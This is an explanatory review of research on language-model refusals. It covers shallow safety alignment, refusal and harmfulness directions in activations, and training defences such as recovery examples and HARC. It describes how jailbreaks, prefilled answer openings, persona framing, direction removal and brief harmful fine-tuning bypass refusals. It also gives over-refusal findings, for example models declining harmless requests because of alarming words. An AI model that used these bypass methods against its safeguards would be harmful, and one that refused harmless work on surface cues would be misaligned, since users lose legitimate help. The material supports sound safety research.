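# Fast refusals in language models and the placement of safety checks

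## What a refusal is and what a fast path would mean

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines a request. Developers train chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud or other serious harm, but these systems sometimes also refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it refuses. Some think a refusal is a quick reaction to patterns learned in training, settled before the model has written a word. Others think the reasoning some models write before answering can change whether they refuse. Refusals based on surface patterns fail on different inputs from refusals based on reasoning, so the two call for different safety checks.

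*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into those where the model cannot do the task and those where it should not. Only the second kind matters for safety. An answer may open with a refusal and then supply what the person wanted, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies answers by what they deliver, as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. It tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. In another 2% of cases, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request.

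### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model cannot go back and delete tokens, so an answer that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way.

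Each run passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes attention layers, which move information between token positions, from the remaining layers, which process information within each position. The activations at the last position of the prompt can therefore reflect the whole request. Researchers treat each list of numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a consistent pattern of change across the numbers, such as the average difference between the activations for requests that a model refuses and those for requests that it answers.

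Developers train a model to refuse mainly after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token on a huge body of text. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that models sometimes refuse even before this later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward step. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then combines these into a general representation of "harmful request", which triggers the refusal. This would explain why they found very few refusal-related components when they analysed the model using pretraining text alone.

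Some newer training encourages responses between full compliance and refusal. The method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which OpenAI used for GPT-5, penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards whatever safe help the model can still give. A model trained this way may answer only part of a borderline request, which a count of refusals captures poorly.

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, between the request and the answer, token by token like any other text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a model without a trace has to settle on refusing or complying at the boundary between the prompt and its first word, while a model with one could do so at the start of the trace, anywhere within it, or at the step from trace to answer.

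### How researchers measure refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, whether or not the requests contain a trick. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Lower is better for both, but neither rate means much alone, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless.

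Both rates also depend on how each study labels the answers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, counted an answer as a refusal when at least three of four classifier models labeled it as one. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, required an explicit statement that the assistant was unable, unwilling or not permitted to help. An evasive answer without such a statement could count as a refusal in the first study but not in the second, so small differences between studies deserve little weight.

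A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Ri and colleagues trained one to predict, from the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace, whether the final answer would be a refusal. They scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Theirs reached 0.84 to 0.95 on four open models, while a probe that saw only the text of the first token stayed near chance. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome that is not yet in the text.

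A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or removing it and observing what the model does. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a refusal direction while models processed harmless requests, and the models refused them. A large enough change in any direction might disturb a model, so good steering experiments include a control. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, random directions of the same size changed refusal rates by at most two percentage points.

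### Three questions inside "pattern matching"

People who call refusals "pattern matching" may mean that the decision comes early, that it follows the wording of the request, or that no later reasoning can alter it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. ("Decision" is the field's usual shorthand for the point at which the outcome settles. It implies nothing about awareness.)

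A model can recognise harm before it refuses, or without refusing at all. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers put a medical model's internal states into words as it read unsafe clinical requests. A safety concern appeared during reading in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal were largely absent until the answer began. With other unsafe requests, the same concern appeared, but no refusal formed and the model complied. The numbers are small, but they are reason enough to ask whether a given experiment has timed recognition or refusal.

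A fast refusal can still depend on what a request means. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the two chemicals together give off a toxic gas. The request contains no violent or criminal word, and the model will write an advertisement for either chemical alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first token, "I", and the model had written no reasoning before that token.

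That makes sense because one pass through the layers has room for an inference. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same model completes it with "Austin". The researchers found an internal step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with the equivalent for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". They caution that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so such cases show that fast inference happens but not how common it is.

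Haiku can also respond quickly and get the meaning wrong. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked it how to detect a bomb and got sensible safety advice. When they spaced out the letters of "bomb" in the same harmless question, it refused and referred to *creating* explosives. They could not find the cause, but they speculate that spelled-out words resemble tricks the model had learned to refuse in training. They present the finding as preliminary. Haiku therefore gave one refusal that depended on a request's meaning and another that depended on its spelling, with no trace in either case.

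Reasoning can revise the decision if different reasoning would have led to a different outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues test this by having a model write five separate traces for one request and then five answers from each trace. If every answer from one trace refuses and every answer from another complies, the outcome varies between traces but hardly at all within them, so the decision depends on the trace. If all 25 answers refuse, the result is ambiguous, because the outcome may have been settled before the trace or the model may have reasoned its way to the same place every time. An accurate early probe leaves the same ambiguity, because an outcome can be predictable and still depend on the steps that lead to it.

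A fast path is a refusal decision that is fixed by the time the model starts writing and that later reasoning does not revise. This definition does not specify whether the decision depends on the request's meaning, so the bleach refusal and the spaced-letters refusal could both qualify.

### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations of refusal give different answers to these questions.

| Explanation | When the outcome settles | Same request in milder words | A different reasoning trace |
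|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Before writing starts | Refusal becomes less likely | Makes no difference |
| Fast recognition of harm | Before writing starts | Refusal stays | Makes no difference |
| Deliberation | During the trace | Refusal stays if the reasoning identifies the harm | Can change the outcome |

Keyword matching would also make a model refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words and comply with harmful ones that contain none. Training could plausibly produce this behavior, because harmful training examples are full of innocent phrasing, and the experiments in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) indicate that such phrasing can become a trigger for refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, adding one unrelated alarming word to a request raised refusals in all eight models tested. But keyword matching alone cannot explain the bleach refusal.

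If a model recognizes harm quickly, paraphrasing a request should have little effect on whether it refuses, but changing the meaning should have a large effect, even when most of the words stay the same. Its errors should cluster where the harm takes several steps to work out. If refusal instead depends on deliberation, early probes should do worse on hard cases, and reasoning should lead the model to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. A model that simply refuses more often after reasoning has become more cautious, not better at distinguishing the two.

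A model may well do both, handling obvious requests by recognition and borderline ones by reasoning. Ri and colleagues caution against reading too much into early decisions, because some requests are so clear that they need no deliberation. An early decision becomes a problem when the request is unclear and the reasoning that follows cannot correct it.

### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

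Dual-process theories in psychology draw this contrast between a fast, automatic process that proposes an answer and a slow, effortful one that checks it. Daniel Kahneman popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for these processes. People tend to skip the check when they feel confident. *A multi-agent AI classroom based on dual-process reasoning hazards* (2026) applies these theories to physics teaching.

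Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to safety training in *STAIR*. They argue that standard methods teach models to decline harmful prompts by instinct. This works for requests with obvious risks, but once an adversarial input gets a model past the opening words of a refusal, the model is likely to comply. They instead train models to analyse the risk step by step before answering, which reduced harmful outputs in their tests.

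The argument describes the training fairly but the machinery only loosely. In a reasoning model, the same layers produce the trace and the answer, so there is no separate second system. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) accordingly treats fast processing as a direct continuation of the text and slow processing as a longer continuation that runs through a chain of thought. The labels also vary between papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) keeps "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. It classes large language models in general as System 2 machines because they write token by token, which means that even an instinctive refusal comes from a System 2 machine.

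Slow thinking in people sometimes only rationalises their first answer, which the physics-teaching study lists as one of four hazards of reasoning. A model's long trace about safety rules could likewise only rationalise a decision already made, so a trace counts as deliberation only if its content can change whether the model refuses. People also often sense that their intuitive answer conflicts with the correct one but give the intuitive answer anyway, a finding from the psychologist Wim De Neys that the appropriateness theory uses. The medical model that registered a concern and complied anyway behaved a little like this, but the resemblance is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

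### Two kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial input, or jailbreak, is a request or context that someone builds to make a model comply where it would otherwise refuse. Some adversarial inputs disguise the request, reword it or put it in an unfamiliar form so that it doesn't trigger the refusal. Whether this works depends on what the model is detecting. Rewording should be enough to defeat keyword matching, but if the model recognizes harm, the disguise should also have to hide the meaning.

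Other inputs leave the request recognisable and act on the start of the model's answer. They make a compliant opening more likely, and the model then tends to continue as it began. The same tendency can also produce refusals. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers began a pretrained model's answers with a short apology, and the model then refused harmless requests too, including one about stopping a Python process. Inputs that encourage a compliant opening do most damage where the first words decide the outcome and nothing later causes the model to reconsider.

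The division roughly follows an older account. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced the failures of safety training to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete when the goals of following instructions and continuing text fluently conflict with safety. Generalisation is mismatched when a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats this as a prominent hypothesis and extends it. Many real attacks combine both approaches, and a model can also recover partway through a response. Lindsey and colleagues watched Haiku begin to comply with a disguised request and refuse only when it reached the start of a new sentence, even though components linked to the harmful topic had already become active.

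## How training ties refusals to the first words of an answer

Fine-tuning on refusals mainly changes how a model begins its answer to a harmful request. Once a harmful answer has begun, the model can continue it almost as well as it could before fine-tuning. Adversarial inputs that act on the start of an answer exploit this effect of safety training.

### What a training example changes

Suppose a supervised fine-tuning example answers a harmful request with "I cannot fulfill your request." The training software computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the refusal, given all the text before it. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is near zero when the probability is close to one and large when the probability is low. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the sum of these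 losses. The gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment.

In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model that would normally answer a harmful request might give "I" a probability of 1% as the first token, for a loss of 4.6. After "I cannot fulfill your", it might give "request" a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.1. The rest of the sentence is ordinary English that the model learned in pretraining, so most of the pressure to change falls on the opening.

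Pretrained models will usually complete a refusal if the first few words are supplied. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two models without safety training, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which answered 69% and 85% of them harmfully. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and most later work on the problem starts from this idea.

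Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even when the second factor is still one. The model will then almost never start the harmful answer, but if something gets it past the first token, it will write the rest.

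The usual training data does not correct this dependence on the first words. People who write example refusals for training do not start with half a harmful answer and then decline. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards or penalises answers the model itself produces, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Later papers give more general reasons why the change is concentrated in the first tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Once an opening is long enough, a pretrained model tends to continue it consistently, which keeps the gradient small at late positions. The first update therefore barely changes the model's predictions there, and the same argument applies to the next update. *Rethinking Deep Alignment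 Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) places more emphasis on position itself. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whatever the training method. Position cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Qi and colleagues later moved the change deeper into the response by altering the examples and keeping the same kind of loss.

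### Comparing aligned and pretrained models

Chat models use very few phrases to begin their refusals. On the same 330 requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 97% of the time.

Qi and colleagues tested where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They collected harmful answers to these requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and fed each answer to the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. At every token, they compared the next-token probabilities of each model's two versions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so deep in a harmful answer the safety-trained version behaved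 much like the one without safety training.

If refusals depend on the first words of an answer, a model should refuse less often when someone else writes those words. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers when it wrote the opening itself, but it completed them in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens and in 57% when given the first 40.

Safety training is also easy to undo. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a small set of harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates, and the first few tokens of its answers changed most. Harmless training could also weaken refusals. After fine-tuning on a summarisation task, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 23% of harmful requests.

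Even the first token of an answer can depend on a request's meaning, as in Haiku's bleach refusal, so these findings don't imply that the model refuses for crude reasons. The comparison shows where in the answer training has its effect, but not which features of the request trigger the refusal.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues propose training on the missing case. Each of their "safety recovery examples" contains a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Ordinary training data lacks such text because it is incoherent and a human writer would be unlikely to produce it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the model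 useful.

The difference from the pretrained model now extended much further into harmful answers. Attack success fell from 42% to 3% when the answer began with five harmful tokens, and from 57% to 4.5% when it began with 40. The improvement was smaller against adversarial suffixes, which attack through the prompt, where success fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate in a standard comparison of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model was still vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data, although often less so than the original.

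For that threat they took the opposite approach, modifying the loss so that later fine-tuning could barely change the probabilities of the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, against 88.9% with the ordinary loss. After fine-tuning on the summarisation task, the rate was 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as with the ordinary loss. Because protecting five tokens preserved most of the model's safety, that safety must have depended mostly on those tokens.

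A model with recovery training can refuse partway through an answer, so its safety depends less on the first words. Refusing late doesn't necessarily involve deliberation, because the model may have learned to react to harmful text wherever it appears, in its own answer as well as in the request.

### What later studies confirmed and limited

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found the same weakness across 32 open models from thirteen families. Adding adversarial text after the prompt raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when models answered directly and by 2.8 when they reasoned first. Controlling how the answer began raised it by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. The researchers attribute much of this gap to training, which teaches models to refuse harmful text in the user's turn but rarely to question text already in their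 own.

Some commercial models from late 2025 resisted this attack. On one test set, controlling the opening of the answer raised the attack success rate from under 2% to more than 75% for two Gemini 3 models, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%. The GPT-5.2 result is harder to interpret because the test used a standard chat interface that may not have given the same control. Claude's interface did, so writing token by token does not make the weakness unavoidable.

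"Shallow" describes the link that training creates between recognising harm and refusing, rather than the recognition itself. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is faint at the words of the answer, but it becomes clear when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though its activations show that it has recognised the harm.

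Other training methods can extend the effect of safety training beyond the first words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. Average suppression of tokens from unsafe answers between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. The models trained in stages also better resisted attempts to control the opening of their answers.

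*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the early decision but has its model write an assessment before it and the reply after it. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply either safer or less safe. The decision therefore controls the reply, but this test alone does not show that the assessment controls the decision.

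### How uniform refusals are

If training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, refusals should sound alike, and in some models they do. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues classified the answers of 16 models and recorded the reason, if any, given in each refusal. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of the 144 such refusals they analyzed, 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama 3.1 models gave no reason in 77% and 68% of their refusals.

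Newer models vary their refusals more. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, and GPT-5.3 gave some reason in 91%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the older templates could be a sign of cruder safety training. But a model can vary its wording even when its first token settles whether it refuses, so varied refusals are weak evidence of deliberation.

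### Training on the refusal, the reason or both

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how training on the stock opening affects a model. They split refusals into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four pretrained models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions. For the harmful requests, one version was trained to respond with only the statement, another with only the rationale, and the third with the statement followed by the rationale. A model trained only on rationales still declines. When asked how to blow up a house, it explains that this is illegal and dangerous, without giving instructions.

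Each version complied with at most 6% of plainly harmful requests. The versions differed much more on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as asking how to blow up a balloon. The table gives their over-refusal rates, which count evasive answers as refusals.

| Model | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 24% | 48% |
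| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 29% | 53% |

Leaving out the statement may make models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. On one of the two harmful test sets, the rationale-only models complied with 3% to 6% of requests, compared with 0% to 2% for the statement-only models. But on adversarial inputs, the rationale-only models did about as well as models trained on both parts, and better than those trained on statements alone.

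Rationales cut to a single sentence, about as long as a statement, worked just as well, so length does not explain the difference. More data made the problem worse for the statement-only Llama, which refused 82% of the harmless requests with 2,048 safety examples instead of 256. The rationale-only version stayed at about 35%.

Several variations on the Llama model suggest that the opening of the training answers causes much of the over-refusal. Moving the statement from the start of the answers to the end reduced over-refusal from 60% to 44%. Replacing it with 15 different phrasings, still at the start, reduced it to 45%. When Kim and Kim instead began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", over-refusal rose from 35% to 55%. A fixed opening on the safety examples, even one containing no refusal, was enough to cause most of the increase seen with the original statement.

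This fits the account of the loss, because when every safety example begins with the same words, the model can remove much of its loss by learning when to produce them. With a few hundred examples, it can do this well enough by relying on alarming words in the request. To test for this, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the Llama model's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72%, while versions trained with other chosen words stayed at 88% to 90%. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance dropped from 60% to 36% in the targeted version but also dropped to 42% in all the others. Each word had only 50 test requests, so the six-point gap is a difference of three answers.

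They also removed the words of each request one at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. For 78 of the 79 harmless requests, the rationale-only Llama depended mainly on words that carried the meaning. The version trained on both parts did so for 7, and for 48 it depended mainly on a risky word.

Prompting the models to reason barely reduced over-refusal. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to every test request, without retraining the models. Over-refusal fell from 60% to 57% in the Llama model trained on both parts and from 35% to 32% in the rationale-only model, so the gap stayed at 25 points. The other models showed no consistent improvement. This is probably because the cue doesn't change the weights, so the model still links alarming words to a stock opening and can refuse in its first word, before any reasoning. The test used only a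 generic cue, and models trained to write reasoning traces could behave differently.

The absolute error rates in these experiments are probably higher than those of commercial models. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused only 17% of the same harmless requests and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones. Its training data is not public, so outsiders can't tell from this comparison what Meta did differently.

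### Comparing training objectives

The training objective, meaning what training rewards or penalises, matters as well as the wording of the examples. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, training with written reasoning added before each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The table shows the range across the three models.

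| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak test | Attack success, StrongREJECT test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 51–59% | 33–72% | 0–17% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35–48% | 7–34% | 36–62% |
| With reasoning | 37–45% | 4–8% | 1–43% |
| ORPO | 3–22% | 0–4% | 32–34% |

Plain fine-tuning left the models vulnerable to many adversarial inputs and made them refuse a large share of harmless requests. Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced over-refusal in all three models but hardly helped on WildJailbreak, the larger of the two adversarial tests. Models trained with ORPO had the lowest attack success rates but still refused about a third of the harmless requests.

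The comparison is slightly uneven because ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts while the others had 20,000. The researchers also detected over-refusal by searching for set phrases, which could miss refusals in unusual words and so undercount them for a model that explains itself at length. The 1% figure for Gemma trained with reasoning therefore deserves particular caution. Even two runs of the same ORPO model differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

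In all three models, Nguyen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced similar refusal directions, while training with reasoning produced a more distinct one. In Llama and Qwen, that direction also built up gradually through the layers, whereas the other two methods produced a sharp peak in the middle. The researchers did not measure how many tokens into an answer the effect of each kind of training reached.

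## What inside the model triggers a refusal

Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods by their refusal directions, an idea researchers had first tested on chat models two years earlier. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the template tokens, the markers that follow every request and tell the model that its own turn is starting. For a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

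r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful request) − (1/n) Σ x(harmless request)

Here x is the list of activations for one request at that layer and position, and n is 128. Each combination of layer and position gives a different r. The researchers tested these on a separate set of requests and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

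Before any steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along r, refusals dropped and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

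Removing the direction was less effective when Llama-2-7B had its default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines. On another set of harmful requests, the model with its refusal direction removed complied 80% of the time without this prompt and 23% of the time with it. In that model, at least, something other than this direction could still prevent a harmful answer.

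The calculation also does not show what the direction represents. The harmful requests were the ones likely to be refused, so the difference between the averages could reflect recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two in July 2025. They had noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, which ends the prompt.

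Zhao and colleagues examined the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. None of these requests contained a jailbreak. The researchers checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those of correctly refused harmful requests or correctly answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by harm, so the activations for a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes grouped by behaviour, and the activations for the same request resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered.

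This gives two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The researchers raise another possible explanation for the grouping. The signal at the end of the prompt might still represent the model's estimate of harm, and the model might refuse a harmless request because that estimate is wrong. Ordinary steering could not show which explanation was right, because adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

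Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. In their "reply inversion" test, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The right answer for a harmful request is then "Certainly", which usually begins a compliant reply, and the right answer for a harmless one is "No", which resembles a refusal. The table gives the two worked examples from their conference slides.

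| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" (direction added) |

Changing the harmfulness direction changed the answer about harm. Adding the refusal direction gave "No" for both requests, even though that is the wrong answer for the bomb request. The refusal direction seems to promote refusal words directly, whatever they mean in context.

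A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may do something shallower than "true refusal", and explained that its name describes its effect on the output. The objection weakens one part of the test. "No" is already the right answer for the cake, so a push towards "No" would leave the answer the same whether or not the model's estimate of harm had changed. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, because a direction that merely caused refusals should not make the model say "Certainly".

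### Refusing a request that the model judges harmless

If the two signals are separate, a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless, meaning only that its activations at the end of the request resemble those for harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when models refused harmless requests, so those refusals had a cause other than the model representing the request as harmful.

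Training could create that trigger. Kim and Kim's models learned to produce a stock opening whenever a request contained alarming words, and this link could work even if the model never judged the request harmful. If so, showing a model more examples of what counts as harmful would do little to reduce over-refusal. The developer would have to make refusal depend more closely on the model's existing judgement of harm.

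A model can also recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Some jailbreaks greatly weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal judgement of harm. This may be why a few updates undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training in Qi and colleagues' experiment, since the updates only had to break the link between recognising harm and refusing.

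Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. That fits Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis that fine-tuning connects many kinds of harm to a common response. But the harmful and harmless requests probably also differed in vocabulary, so some of the "harm" signal may be a reaction to alarming words. Measuring how much would require tests that vary harm and vocabulary separately.

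Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, on requests that the chat models had handled wrongly. These included jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, as well as harmful requests that the models had answered without a jailbreak and harmless ones they had refused.

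Latent Guard roughly matched or beat Llama Guard 3. The gap was large on persuasion prompts aimed at Qwen2, where Zhao and colleagues report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard got a quarter of those prompts wrong, and a test made up of a model's mistakes is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary traffic. Latent Guard also needs access to the model's activations, so customers who use a model only through a company's interface cannot build such a detector themselves.

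### How adversarial inputs weaken each signal

Latent Guard depends on the harmfulness signal surviving an attack. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARC* with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured both signals at the end of the prompt for three types of successful adversarial input. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama, where the two directions are most distinct.

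| Input | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmful request with persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Harmful request, reworded | Suppressed | Active |
| Harmful request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |

Persona framing, which asks the model to play a character, led the model to recognise the harm but not refuse, the failure Zhao and colleagues had described. The other two types hid the harm, so a detector that reads only the request could miss them.

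The rewording result is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. This does not fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. At the least, activity along the refusal direction in one late layer does not guarantee a refusal.

They then measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For persona framing and rewording, both signals were strong again while the model was writing the harmful text, but by then it had already begun to comply. The disguised code produced only a weak signal even here. *Any-Depth Alignment* had similarly found that signs of recognition grow as a harmful answer gets longer.

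### Training the two signals together

HARC stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, a training method meant to make each signal bring the other with it. Let p(harm) and p(refusal) be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

where m is a chosen threshold. The loss falls to zero only when both signals reach m. For a harmless request it is max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal)), which penalises any activity along either direction. The method applies these losses at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in two to four layers. It also trains on ordinary refusals and includes a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were before.

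Chua and colleagues tested the result against four types of jailbreak. The table gives average attack success and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. RepBend is an earlier method that also changes a model's activations.

| Added training | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
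| Plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Other methods sometimes had lower attack success rates than HARC, but RepBend achieved this by refusing almost everything. HARC reduced both attack success and over-refusal on these tests and barely changed average general-ability scores. On a second over-refusal test, the rate rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell for Qwen.

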